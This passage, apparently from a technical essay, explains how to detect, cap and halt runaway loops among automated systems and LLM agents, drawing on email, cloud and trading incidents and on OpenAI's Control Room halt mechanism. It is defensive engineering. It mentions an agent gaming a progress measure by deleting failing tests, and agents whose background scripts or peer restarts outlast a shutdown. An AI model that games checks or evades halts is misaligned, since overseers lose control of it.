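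The method stores only two states, but it runs three ticks for each tick the slow copy advances. It also needs a second copy that can safely run ahead, which is easy in a simulation but impractical for agents that send real emails or spend real money.

Hashing and Floyd's search miss loops in which the state keeps changing, such as the Amazon booksellers' rising prices or replies that quote the whole previous message. They can also miss loops between LLM agents, whose messages may differ by a few words each time.

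A better description of the state sometimes solves this. Each bookseller's price was about 1.268 times its price the day before, so a monitor that recorded this ratio would have found the pattern. For conversations, a monitor could compare embeddings, as Kong and colleagues did, and raise an alarm when the meaning stops changing. But agents with a fixed task should stay on the subject, so a productive discussion could also set off the alarm.

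### Counting actions and tracing causes

A simpler monitor counts how often an agent takes the same action. The accounting agent that ran up a $50,000 bill averaged more than four paid calls a second. If those calls were evenly spaced, an alarm set at 100 calls a minute would have gone off within about 24 seconds.

The difficulty is deciding which actions count as the same. A monitor that requires identical text misses an agent that rewords each failed request. One that counts every use of a tool catches the rewording but may flag an agent correctly processing 500 invoices. An alarm based on total repetitions would eventually flag even the two servers that signal each other every minute. One based on rate would not, but it could miss a slow loop like the nine-day exchange between Ash and Flux.

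A monitor can avoid much of this guesswork if every event carries causal identifiers: its own number, the number of the event that triggered it and the number of the event that started the chain. In the toy case, message 4 records message 3 as its cause, and message 3 records message 2. By following these links back, the monitor can detect that one answer from A led to another, which is a self-triggering loop even if the agents use different words each time.

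Causal identifiers would also have shown that Wikipedia's Xqbot and DarknessBot weren't in a loop, because they would have traced each bot's edit to a different editor's decision to rename the article.

The method fails wherever an agent doesn't pass the identifiers on. If an agent responds to a change in a shared document without recording which change it was, its response looks like the start of a new chain. The identifiers can also be lost when a message passes through another company's system. LLM agents are harder still to trace because they usually respond to a whole conversation. The latest message may have prompted the reply, but an instruction from an hour earlier may have determined what the agent did.

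Even a perfect causal record wouldn't show which loops are useful, because every LLM agent that plans, acts and observes would appear in it as a loop. The monitor also needs a measure of progress, such as the number of failing tests, missing fields or unresolved complaints. It can then raise an alarm if the agents keep acting but the measure stops improving. This works however much the agents' wording changes, and it doesn't flag repetition that makes progress.

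Whoever sets an alarm for lack of progress must still decide how long to wait. Suppose an agent repairing a program has 12 failing tests, then 9, 9, 9 and finally 2. An alarm after two attempts without improvement would go off just before the drop to 2. Shapira and colleagues' agent failed many times before its email service worked, and a simple measure of success would have stayed at zero until the end.

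A progress measure can also miss a loop if the agent can change the measure without doing the work. For example, an agent that deletes failing tests would seem to make steady progress. Many conversations have no obvious measure, and for those a team may have to combine a causal record with a limit on how long the chain can run before a person reviews it.

### Estimating the branching ratio from event times

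The branching ratio is simple to estimate when causal identifiers are complete. If 1,000 actions directly triggered 800 others, the ratio is 0.8. The count should leave out the newest actions, because they may not have had all their effects yet. Often, though, an observer knows only when events happened. This is usually the case in financial markets, where nobody records which trade prompted which.

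The observer can then fit a Hawkes process, the model from earlier in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. The method assigns each event a set of possible causes. Suppose outside events arrive at a rate of 0.5 per second, the branching ratio is 0.8 and the memory time is one second. An event has just occurred, and there were earlier events one second and three seconds before it. Their contributions to the current rate are

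- 0.5 from outside,
- 0.8e⁻¹ ≈ 0.294 from the event one second earlier,
- 0.8e⁻³ ≈ 0.040 from the event three seconds earlier.

The total is 0.834, so the new event has a 60% chance of coming from outside, a 35% chance of being a response to the more recent event and a 5% chance of being a response to the older one. Adding up these probabilities over the whole record gives an estimate of how many responses each event triggered. The observer uses these estimates to improve the initial guesses and repeats the calculation until the estimates settle.

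In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012), Filimonov and Sornette applied a Hawkes model to price changes in E-mini S&P 500 futures, contracts based on an index of US shares, from 1998 to 2010. They concluded that the branching ratio had risen steadily, and attributed the rise to automated trading. In later years the ratio was about 0.7 to 0.8, which means that 70% to 80% of price changes were responses to earlier ones.

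In *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013) analysed the same contract and found a ratio close to 1 throughout 1998 to 2011. In their view, automation had made the market react faster but hadn't changed how much it reacted to itself.

The two teams made different assumptions about how quickly an event's influence fades. Filimonov and Sornette assumed exponential decay and fitted the model to 30-minute windows. Hardiman and colleagues used two-month periods and a power law, under which influence fades much more slowly. They found effects lasting up to a million seconds, or about 12 days. A 30-minute window would miss most of these slow responses.

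Hardiman and colleagues tested this explanation with simulated markets whose true ratio was always 1. They varied only the speed of the fastest responses, to match the trend in the real market. When they analysed the simulations with Filimonov and Sornette's method, the estimated ratio was below 1 and rose over the years. The apparent rise in the real market could therefore mean that more responses had become fast enough to fit into the window.

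Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, replied that the longer periods had created a different error. They simulated price changes that never triggered each other, so the true ratio was zero, and matched each day's average rate to the real market's. When they joined the days into two-month periods and fitted a Hawkes model, the estimated ratio was close to 1 for nearly all of 1998–2012.

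The model used a constant rate for outside events, so it counted clusters of events on busy days as chain reactions. Even modest changes in the outside rate caused large errors. In another simulation, the true ratio was 0.5 throughout, but the rate of outside events differed by 40% between the two halves, and the estimated ratio was 0.9. A standard test of how well the model fitted the data didn't reveal the problem in the simulations with changing daily rates.

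Real markets contain many such outside shocks. At about 2 p.m. on 18 September 2007, the US Federal Reserve announced an interest rate of 4.75%. Investors had expected 5%, and trading activity jumped almost at once. Hardiman and colleagues had adjusted for the usual daily pattern, in which trading is busiest near the opening and close, but that couldn't account for a surprise on a particular afternoon. Filimonov and Sornette argue that the model would therefore have treated much of the jump as self-excitation.

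If a company announcement wakes 500 agents and each sends one message within a minute, the burst could look like a chain reaction even if no agent has read another's message. Limiting replies wouldn't prevent the next burst, because the agents are responding to the announcement rather than to each other.

Each side showed convincingly how the other's method could go wrong, but neither simulation can establish the market's true ratio. Short windows can miss slow responses, while long ones are more likely to mix periods with different levels of outside activity. A fitted ratio near 1 is, by itself, weak evidence that a system is close to running away.

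Sornette returned to the problem in October 2026 with a method that compares four explanations for a burst: a temporary rise in the branching ratio, more events from outside, both, or neither. It uses a standard score that weighs how well each explanation fits the data against its complexity. The timing of events helps distinguish the explanations because responses tend to follow their causes at characteristic delays, while outside events arrive independently of earlier events.

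In simulations where the ratio rose to 1.35 for eight memory times, this method detected the episode 71% of the time. When outside events increased fivefold instead, it wrongly reported a ratio above 1 in only 0.5% of runs. The method used the true memory time in both cases. In a simpler version that included only self-triggering, assuming a memory time twice the true value increased false alarms during outside surges from 4% to 34%.

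A ratio only slightly above 1 is hard to detect. Sornette's method needs about 2,000 events during the episode to have an even chance of detecting a ratio of 1.05, and enough time afterwards to observe their effects. A brief episode in a small group of agents may not produce that many events.

Waiting for responses also delays a warning. In the MERS outbreak, the method needed data up to 11 June to establish that transmission had collapsed around 28 May. That delay was about the typical time between one patient falling ill and the next. For agents that respond within seconds, a delay of about one response time might be acceptable.

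People who run their own agents can also trigger events at random times and count what follows, which observers of a stock market usually can't do. Suppose a team injects 1,000 harmless test messages and finds 4,000 more actions than in comparable periods without them. On average, each message led to four further actions. If the branching ratio m is the same throughout the chain, m/(1 − m) = 4, so m = 0.8. Outside shocks may make this estimate noisier, but they shouldn't systematically raise it, because the team chose the times at random.

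## Limits that keep a loop finite

With a branching ratio of 0.8, every chain eventually dies out, but it can run to any length first. A fixed limit on length ends a loop whatever the agents decide. Email engineers needed such limits long before LLM agents existed, because mail servers, mailing lists and holiday auto-replies all respond to messages by sending more.

### Counts that travel with a message

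Every server that handles an email adds a line marked "Received" to its header. A server can count these lines and reject a message that has too many. IETF's *SMTP* (2025), a draft revision of the main email standard by the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes this method as effective but rarely optimal, and recommends a limit of at least 100 lines. Servers don't have to remember anything, since the lines travel with the message. The method fails if a server on the route deletes the lines. A Cisco email appliance stops a message at 100 lines but also lets administrators remove the lines, which Cisco warns often leads to a bad loop.

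A hop count limits how long a chain can get, but not how widely it can branch. Bernstein (1997), in *Tools in the war on mail loops*, imagines a user with three email accounts who sets each one to forward its mail to the other two, so that every message reaches all three. Every copy then produces two more. With a limit of 50 hops, the sender would receive 2⁵⁰ (about 1.1 quadrillion) failure notices, which at a million a second would take 36 years to arrive.

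Bubble, a tool for building apps, has the same gap. Bubble's *Infinite recursion protection* describes a setting that limits how many times in a row workflows can schedule themselves or each other. If one workflow directly schedules 1,000 others, they all have a depth of 1 and the limit doesn't affect them.

Databases limit depth too. Databricks' *Common table expression (CTE)* gives a default limit of 100 steps for a query that feeds its results back into itself. Past that limit, the query fails with an error. Microsoft's SQL Server lets triggers set each other off up to 32 levels deep. Beyond that, it cancels the whole transaction, including the change that started the chain. In the earlier example of linked salaries and allowances, the accountant would get no rise, which is easier to correct than 16 rises.

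Amazon's Lambda service runs small programs, called functions, in response to events. A function can form a loop if it reads messages from and writes results to the same queue. According to AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops*, this often happens because a programmer used the same value for the source and the target. Lambda attaches a count to each event and, after about 16 runs in one chain, stops the next run. In August 2026, AWS extended this protection to all its commercial regions.

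Lambda can detect a loop only if the count is passed along at every step. It can't detect a loop that passes through Amazon's DynamoDB database, or one in which the function uses an old version of Amazon's programming library. The protection can also discard harmless messages. According to the AWS Compute Blog, when a function receives messages in batches, Lambda uses the highest count in the batch and drops every message in it if that count exceeds 16.

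Lambda can send the event it stopped to a separate queue, where someone can inspect it. AWS warns against choosing a queue that triggers the same function, because that creates another loop. Lambda would stop that loop too, unless the owner had turned off loop detection.

### Caps on turns

Agent frameworks usually limit a run of the program instead of attaching a count to each message. They differ in what they count:

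| Framework | Unit | Limit | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | Messages, tokens or seconds | Chosen by the developer | The run ends and returns its messages |
| LangGraph | Super-steps | 10,007 by default | The run fails with an error |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Turns | 10 by default in Python | The run fails, or returns an answer prepared in advance |

A turn in OpenAI's framework is one call to the model plus any tools the model requests. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes the limit on turns, and a code listing on Tessl, a documentation site, gives the default.

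In LangGraph, all steps running in parallel share one super-step, according to LangChain's *Graph API*. In the LangChain forum thread *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi asked how an agent with a limit of 50 had made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls. Another user, pawel-twardziak, replied that each round of tool calls counts once, however many tools it uses, so the run had taken only about 34 super-steps.

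Adding code around model calls can also reduce the number of calls a limit allows. In pawel-twardziak's calculation, a limit of 50 allows 25 model calls in a simple agent. If a developer adds one piece of code that runs before every model call and another that runs after it, only 12 calls fit, because each piece takes its own super-step.

A message cap can end a run too early or too late, and an example in Microsoft's AutoGen documentation shows both. In *Termination*, one agent writes a haiku about Paris, another criticises it, and each run is capped at three messages. The first run's three messages include the user's request, so it ends after the critic wrongly complains that the first line is a syllable short, before the writer can respond. In the second run, the writer submits a new version, the critic approves it, and the writer uses the third message to say thank you.

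Microsoft's remedy is to stop the agents when the critic writes "APPROVE" or after ten messages, whichever comes first. AutoGen also lets developers require both conditions, but then the agents can continue indefinitely despite the message cap if the critic never approves.

### Two agents whose counters reset

Suppose a customer asks for a refund. A support agent looks up the account, decides the request is a billing matter and hands it to a billing agent. The billing agent decides it is a support matter and hands it back. Each agent has a cap of 10 turns, but its counter resets whenever it receives the task.

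| Handovers so far | Agent at work | Its counter when it finishes | Total turns on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Support | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | Billing | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | Support | 4 | 11 |
| 3 | Billing | 3 | 14 |
| 199 | Billing | 3 | 700 |

Neither counter gets past 4, so the pair never stops. A single counter for the whole task fixes this. With a limit of 20, the software stops the billing agent two turns into its third attempt and can pass the refund to a person.

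A hop count also works if the task carries a record of how many times it has been handed over. With a limit of five, the software blocks the sixth handover, after 21 turns. Each agent still needs its own cap, because otherwise it could keep working forever without handing the task over. Together, the limits allow at most six stints of 10 turns, or 60 turns in total.

A shared counter is better if the agents can split the task and work in parallel, because it covers all the parts. But every agent's software has to be able to reach it, which may be impractical if the billing agent belongs to another company. With a hop count, the other company only has to pass the count on.

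In OpenAI's framework, a handover from one agent to another continues the same run, so it doesn't reset the turn limit. OpenAI also advises developers to treat a wait for human approval as a pause instead of a new turn, which keeps the count consistent. AutoGen's stopping conditions, however, reset automatically after each run, so the agents get a fresh allowance each time if a program starts a new run for every reply. AG2, which is derived from AutoGen, has separate caps for one agent's automatic replies and for the rounds in a whole group chat.

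In the toy case, a cap on each run would do nothing at all, because no run lasts longer than one turn.

### Budgets for money and time

A budget limits the damage directly, whatever the agents are doing. How well it works depends on the period it covers. Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, retells a second-hand story about a research system in which two agents exchanged messages for eleven days, until someone opened a bill for $47,000. That is about $178 an hour. The accounting agent described earlier spent roughly the same amount in less than an hour.

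An hourly limit of $500 would have stopped the accounting agent within about 36 seconds if it spent at a steady rate, but would never have stopped the research agents. A total limit of $5,000 would have stopped the accounting agent within six minutes and the research agents after about 28 hours. It may therefore be worth setting both limits.

Agents that share a budget can overspend if they check it at the same moment. If 20 agents each see that $1 remains and start a $1 call, they exceed the budget by $19. The software can prevent this by reserving the cost before each call. It also needs accurate usage figures, so AutoGen's token limit works only if the agents report their usage. AutoGen checks the limit only after an agent has finished responding, so one long response can exceed it.

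Time limits are simple to enforce but are a poor measure of work. An agent could use all its time waiting for a person to approve something. At the accounting agent's average speed, a ten-minute limit would have allowed 2,500 calls costing about $8,300.

### Refusing repeats and waiting between replies

Bernstein handles the case of the three accounts by detecting duplicates. When an account forwards a message, it adds a "Delivered-To" line with its own address, and it refuses any message that already has that line. The original message then reaches each account by a few routes, and the accounts refuse six forwarded copies. If only one of the three accounts follows the rule, the other two can still pass the message back and forth until it reaches the hop limit, which produces a few hundred failure notices instead of quadrillions.

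This works because the address stays the same. LLM agents can reword a request each time, so their software would have to give each task a fixed identifier and check that instead. The identifier also has to distinguish a loop from a legitimate repeat, such as a manager asking for the same report every Monday.

A cooling-off period allows repeats only after a delay. For example, *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004) recommends that a holiday auto-reply go to the same sender at most once in seven days. It also says that an automatic responder "MUST NOT blindly send a response for every message received", which prohibits the behaviour of A and B.

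Suppose two colleagues are both on holiday, and a message that one of them scheduled earlier goes out to the other. The recipient's auto-reply program answers that its owner is away, and the sender's program replies to that. The exchange ends after these two automatic replies because the recipient's program has already answered this sender. The program ignores the extra message instead of saving it, so nothing restarts the exchange a week later. A program that saved the message and answered it after seven days would only slow the loop down, as Minecraft's cap on scheduled updates does.

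Another of Moore's rules would end the exchange even sooner. Automatic replies should carry a line that identifies them as automatic, and other programs shouldn't answer messages that have it. The seven-day rule is a useful backup when a program leaves the line out.

A similar rule keeps an undeliverable failure notice from producing another one. A server sends failure notices with an empty return address, and the IETF draft prohibits sending a notice to an empty address.

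### Weaker responses and single owners

Damping means that an agent makes only part of the change it would otherwise make. It suits balancing loops that overshoot. Suppose a ticket queue is 10 people too long, and the seller's agent raises the price so much that 22 leave. The queue is now 12 people too short, and the next correction overshoots by even more. If the agent makes only half the price change and 11 people leave, the queue is one person too short.

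Damping slows a reinforcing loop but doesn't stop it. If the two Amazon booksellers had moved their prices only a tenth of the way towards the intended prices each time, the prices would have risen more slowly but still without limit.

A dead zone is a range in which agents do nothing. The earlier pair of editors, one shortening paragraphs over 100 words and the other lengthening those under 120, had no such range. If the first acts only above 120 words and the second only below 100, both leave a 110-word paragraph alone. The loop can still continue if their edits are large enough to move a paragraph from one side of the dead zone to the other. If one editor cuts 60 words and the other adds 60, a paragraph could go from 130 words to 70 and back forever.

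Giving a resource a single owner removes the conflict without counting anything. If only one agent can edit the company's home page, the English and French agents can't undo each other's work. They can still send contradictory requests, so the owner needs a rule for choosing between them. The owner may also crash while other agents are waiting for it, so engineers often make ownership expire unless the owner renews it. But a slow owner may then resume editing after another agent has taken over.

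### Ranking functions

A ranking function gives a stronger guarantee than damping or a dead zone. It assigns each state of the system a whole number that falls with every step and can't go below zero, like the shortfall in the budget example. If the number starts at V, the system can take at most V steps.

Bernstein designed a ranking function for mail servers. The internet's address system lists the servers that accept mail for each address and gives each server a preference number. Bernstein defines a server's distance from the address as this number, or 100,000 if the server isn't on the list. Special cases have higher values, up to 999,999. A server may forward a message only to a server with a smaller distance. For example, a message might start at a server that isn't on the list, move to a backup server numbered 20, and then move to the main server numbered 10. It can't go back, because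 that would increase the distance.

Bernstein proves that the distance always falls when a server follows the usual forwarding rule. The rule lets a server choose a destination with preference number p only if none of the server's own names has a number of p or lower on the list. The server's distance is therefore greater than p, while the destination's is at most p.

A message that fails becomes a failure notice addressed to the sender, which may be far away. If that fails too, a final notice goes to the local administrator. The distance can rise at each of these changes, but there are only two of them. One can combine everything into a single number by giving ordinary messages a stage of 2, failure notices 1 and final notices 0, and calculating

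1,000,000 × stage + distance.

Each change of stage lowers this number by a million and can add back at most 999,999, so the number always falls. It starts below three million, so the loop must end, though it may take a long time.

The proof assumes that every server follows the rules, and Bernstein warns that servers that don't can defeat any method of preventing loops. A mailing list also changes the destination, which can raise the distance again, so for mailing lists Bernstein relies on the Delivered-To lines.

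The number of turns left is also a ranking function, and a developer can add it to any loop. It falls whether or not the agents achieve anything. If the ranking function instead measured the remaining work, such as the number of unresolved complaints, the loop would end when the job was done. But few tasks for LLM agents have a measure of remaining work that keeps falling, because fixing one problem can create another.

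If one action can trigger several others, the limit must also cover the total number of actions. A task can start with an allowance of 50 actions. Each action uses one and divides the rest among the actions it triggers. Under this rule, Bernstein's three accounts would handle at most 50 copies of a message, whereas the hop limit of 50 allowed quadrillions. Some branches might use up their share early while others still had some left.

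### Why a lower branching ratio isn't a bound

Lowering the branching ratio makes long chains rarer but doesn't rule them out. If A and B each answer a message with 90% probability, their exchanges average 10 messages, but about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰) go past 50. At 10,000 exchanges a day, about 52 would run that long.

If the probability falls to 80%, the average exchange has five messages and only about one exchange a week goes past 50. That is good enough for many purposes, and it works without cutting any conversations off. But a new model or a change in instructions could raise the probability again, and a cap of 50 messages would still limit the length of every exchange if that happened.

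The cap alone doesn't keep typical exchanges short, though. If A and B answered every message, each exchange would reach 50 messages, and 10,000 exchanges a day would produce 500,000. If they answered 80% of messages, the total would be about 50,000. A team that can both cap exchanges and lower the reply rate probably should.

### Choosing the number

Limits that once looked generous can become too low. Bernstein noted in 1997 that legitimate emails sometimes took 20 hops, and SparkPost's mail server has a default limit of 20 "Received" lines. Vetterlein (2023), in *suspected mail loop*, described a genuine message from IBM that a server flagged because it had 29 of these lines, though a limit of 100 would have let it through.

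The same thing happens with software agents. In *Recursive Loop error stopping lambda execution*, Lambda's loop detection stopped a user's deliberate loop at the 16th round. A function's owner can turn the detection off, but then has to supply another limit.

LangGraph, by contrast, has raised its default limit from 25 steps to 10,007, though a tutorial by Machine Learning Plus still gives the old figure. LangChain acknowledges that complex programs can reach the default naturally, but its example of a higher limit is 1,000, about a tenth of the current default. The new limit does keep a loop finite, but if each step contained one call at the accounting agent's average price of $3.30, a run could cost about $33,000 before it stopped.

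A low cap can waste work and, worse, may stop an agent between two steps that belong together, such as charging a customer and sending the ticket. What happens at the limit therefore matters as much as how high it is. nirgi found that LangGraph's error at the limit discarded the partial answer. The reply on the forum suggests saving the state after each step, so that someone can recover the work or continue with a higher limit. An agent can also finish cleanly if its software warns it a few steps before the limit.

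The best cap depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a team has records of 10,000 legitimate runs and also expects 100 runs that would never stop on their own. Cutting off a legitimate run costs $20 in repairs.

| Cap in steps | Legitimate runs cut off | Total cost at $0.10 a step | Total cost at $1 a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | $10,200 | $12,000 |
| 40 | 100 | $2,400 | $6,000 |
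| 80 | 10 | $1,000 | $8,200 |
| 160 | 0 | $1,600 | $16,000 |

The totals include the repairs and the steps taken by the endless runs. Of these caps, 80 is the best when each step adds little to the total. If each step adds ten times as much, 40 is better, even though it cuts off ten times as many legitimate runs.

To make such a table, the team needs records of runs that no cap cut short. If the existing limit is 50 steps, the logs can't show how many tasks would have finished in 60. The team also has to remove the runs that were only looping, because including them would make the cap too high. A small sample gives little information about rare long tasks. If none of 300 runs took more than 80 steps, up to about 1% of all runs could still do so, at 95% confidence.

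Tasks vary in length, so a single cap will usually be too low for some and too high for others. *Explicit max_turns on task create*, from the documentation of the agent manager Bernstein, describes a limit calculated from the task's complexity, the model's speed and the time allowed. The user can replace it with an exact number if experience suggests a better one.

On LangChain's forum, pawel-twardziak recommends setting tight limits on model and tool calls based on the product's needs, and a general limit 5 to 10 times the longest expected run. The tight limits end a run cleanly, and the general one catches loops that they miss. This is sensible if steps are cheap, but at $3.30 a call, a run even five times the longest expected length may cost more than the owner is willing to lose.

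## Stopping a chain reaction that is under way

A cap set in advance works even if nobody is watching. If a chain has no cap, or one that is far too high, it keeps growing until a person or program notices it and steps in. If activity doubles every 10 seconds and a person takes five minutes to respond, it doubles 30 times in that period, which multiplies it by 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion.

### How much growth a delay allows

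If activity doubles every D seconds and the response takes T seconds, activity grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) in the meantime:

| Response time | Doubling every 10 seconds | Doubling every minute | Doubling every 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1.4 | 1.06 | 1.006 |
| 35 seconds | 11 | 1.5 | 1.04 |
| 5 minutes | 1.07 billion | 32 | 1.4 |
| 1 hour | over 10¹⁰⁸ | over 10¹⁸ | 64 |

No real system reaches the largest of these numbers, because it runs out of agents, server capacity or budget first. If a chain starts with one of 1,000 agents and each can act only once, it would run out of agents after just over 10 doublings, probably within three minutes. Someone who steps in after five minutes can only clean up the effects. If the agents can act repeatedly, by then they will be running as fast as their servers or budgets allow.

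The response time includes noticing the problem, deciding what to do and waiting for the decision to take effect. Suppose an alarm goes off at 100 actions a minute and serious harm begins at 100,000. That thousandfold increase takes about 10 doublings, so if activity doubles every 10 seconds, there are about 100 seconds to act. A person who needs five minutes to respond could contain the chain reaction only if activity took at least 30 seconds to double.

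Making the alarm ten times as sensitive adds only 3.3 doublings, or 33 seconds, to the time available to stop the loop, and will probably cause more false alarms. If every agent waits twice as long before it responds, the doubling time also doubles, which adds 100 seconds. Slowing the agents can therefore help more than a more sensitive alarm when the loop is fast.

An automatic brake can stop a chain reaction from growing by blocking only some of the responses. At a branching ratio of m, it must block more than 1 − 1/m of them, or more than a third at a ratio of 1.5. But many more actions can follow before the chain ends. If 1,000 actions are pending when the brake cuts the ratio to 0.9, the agents will carry out 10,000 actions on average, including the original 1,000. A complete halt avoids the other 9,000 but also stops any useful work.

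### The five-second pause on 6 May 2010

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 tested an automatic brake. Staff of the US futures and share regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), issued *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) twelve days later and a final report almost five months after the crash. According to extracts published by TraderPlanet, share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% in minutes.

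According to the final report, a large investor began selling 75,000 E-mini futures contracts at 2:32 p.m. The investor's program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Some of the buyers were high-frequency traders, automated firms that hold what they buy only briefly. There were few other buyers, so these firms began reselling the contracts to each other. In 14 seconds, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

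Those trades counted towards the volume, so the program sold faster. This gave the firms more contracts to pass around, which raised the volume again. The investor had apparently treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. One of the report's lessons, reprinted in Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), is that volume is not a reliable guide to how much selling a volatile market can absorb.

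At 2:45:28 p.m., software at CME, the Chicago exchange, paused E-mini trading for five seconds. It does this when the next trade would set off a series of stop-loss orders (instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level) that would push the price outside a set range. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and soon began to recover. The investor's program kept selling until about 2:51 p.m., while prices were rising, so the pause seems to have broken the chain even though the original trigger was still active.

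The five-second pause was about 30,000 times as long as the memory time of 167 microseconds that researchers later fitted to CME data, so the fastest reactions had time to lapse and slower buyers had time to place orders. The regulators concluded that a pause can let traders reconsider and programs reset. But this was a single event, and prices might have been about to turn anyway.

The pause also covered only the futures. *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), a summary of the final report, describes a second crisis in individual shares. Many firms had their own automatic stops, which pulled them out of the market as prices moved. Each stop made sense for the firm that used it, but together they removed most of the buyers. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their levels a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share.

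The market-wide circuit breaker was set to trigger only if the Dow Jones index fell 10%. The Dow fell nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, so the circuit breaker never triggered.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US trading firm, had no working automatic stop on 1 August 2012. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm describes the failure. Knight was updating a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician copied the new code to only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, incoming orders activated an old function meant to send small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight had moved that counter to another part of the system in 2005, so the function kept sending orders.

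In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders at Knight Capital led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The firm lost over $460 million, or about $170,000 a second.

This loop ran at a roughly constant rate instead of doubling, so each minute of delay cost about the same. A response that took five minutes would have cost about $51 million at the average rate. The accounting agent that kept retrying a failed correction would have spent about $4,200 in the same time. Whether a person can stop a steady loop in time depends mostly on its cost per minute.

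Knight's staff also made the problem worse when they suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it worked. This activated the old function on those servers too. They could have disconnected all eight servers without diagnosing the fault. Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

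The account in which the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The positions eventually came to about $6.65 billion, counting both shares bought and shares sold short. If they grew at an even rate, they passed the limit in less than a second.

Knight needed a circuit breaker on its own orders or holdings. Circuit breakers on share prices were a poor substitute because the firm could build up a huge position in a heavily traded stock without moving its price much.

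### Too many halts on 24 August 2015

After the flash crash, US exchanges introduced automatic pauses for individual shares. Under the version in force in 2015, a share's price had to stay within a band around its average over the previous five minutes. The band typically extended 5% or 10% either side of that average, and was wider just after the market opened. If quotes stayed at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stopped for at least five minutes.

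On 24 August 2015, US share prices dropped sharply at the opening after Chinese shares fell. *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015*, a research note by SEC staff, reports 1,278 trading halts that day in 471 shares and exchange-traded products, an average of 2.7 each. Many of these products were funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share.

Traders normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They couldn't do this reliably while some of the shares in the basket had no current price, so many withdrew. Some funds then fell much further than the shares they held, which set off more halts. BlackRock, a large manager of these funds, was among those that said the halts added to the disruption.

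The circuit breaker would be its own node in a triggering graph. A falling price triggers a halt, the halt drives away traders in related products, and their absence makes more prices fall.

It is hard to say how much of the disruption this loop caused, because the falling market would have produced halts and wild prices even without it. The exchanges responded by changing how shares reopen after a pause. The contrast with 2010 suggests that a breaker works better when it pauses interdependent things at the same time and there is a plan for restarting them.

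### Why stopping one agent may not be enough

An exchange can pause all trading in a contract because every trade passes through it. A group of LLM agents may have no such central point, and work that an agent started can continue after the agent has stopped.

Background jobs, such as Ash's scripts and Flux's recurring check for messages, are one reason a chain reaction can be hard to stop. Revoking access may work better than finding and stopping each job, since a forgotten script can't send email once its password no longer works.

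A chain reaction can also resume after a shutdown if messages are still waiting in a queue. Suppose agent B has 200 unread messages from A when its owner shuts it down. If the owner restarts B the next morning, B answers all 200, and A answers those replies. The owner should inspect the queue before restarting B rather than delete everything in it, because it could contain a genuine order.

Agents that are still running may restart the work of those that have been stopped. Suppose a company runs twelve agents and, as a sensible precaution against crashes, has told each to replace any agent that has been silent for a minute. An employee who wants to stop the group shuts down one agent every 20 seconds, but the first is back by the time the employee reaches the fourth, so no more than three are ever down at once. The employee has to block replacements first or stop all twelve together.

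An automatic responder can make things worse if it tries to repair the fault as well as stop it. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then compound it by acting on it further. Knight's staff did much the same. The safest first response is probably a simple one that doesn't depend on understanding the cause.

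### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI states in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it can stop the output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The system that does this covers AI training, evaluation and data processing, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. It doesn't cover OpenAI's public services, which have separate procedures.

*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a suspect job. A monitoring system sends the job's number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. The refusal can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions for a short time instead of checking afresh at every request. OpenAI is trying to shorten this delay.

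If a group of agents doubles its activity every 10 seconds, a 35-second delay lets that activity grow by a factor of about 11. At Knight's average rate of loss, the same delay would have cost about $6 million instead of $460 million.

But the 35 seconds starts only once a person or program has decided to intervene. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published three months earlier, describes a much slower procedure. The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't. If those two steps take an hour, shortening the last one to 35 seconds makes little difference.

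Monitors can now also pause a job directly when the risk is high, 凤凰网 reports, which removes most of the hour in the cases they detect. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) mentions an earlier alert that did not lead to the expected stop. But such monitoring takes a lot of computing. In August, OpenAI estimated that it used about 20% as much as the model activity it checked.

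Control Room refuses all requests if it breaks down or if someone tampers with it. This is a sensible default for research, where a false alarm mainly wastes time. It would be riskier for agents that run a hospital's bookings or quote prices that other traders rely on, because a halt can cause problems for whatever depends on the halted part, as happened in August 2015.

Blocking a job's requests for model output also stops any replacement agents in that job and prevents replies to queued messages. It doesn't stop ordinary scripts that agents started earlier, because those run without a model. Stopping them requires a separate control on the machine where they run.

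### Whether safe agents make a safe group

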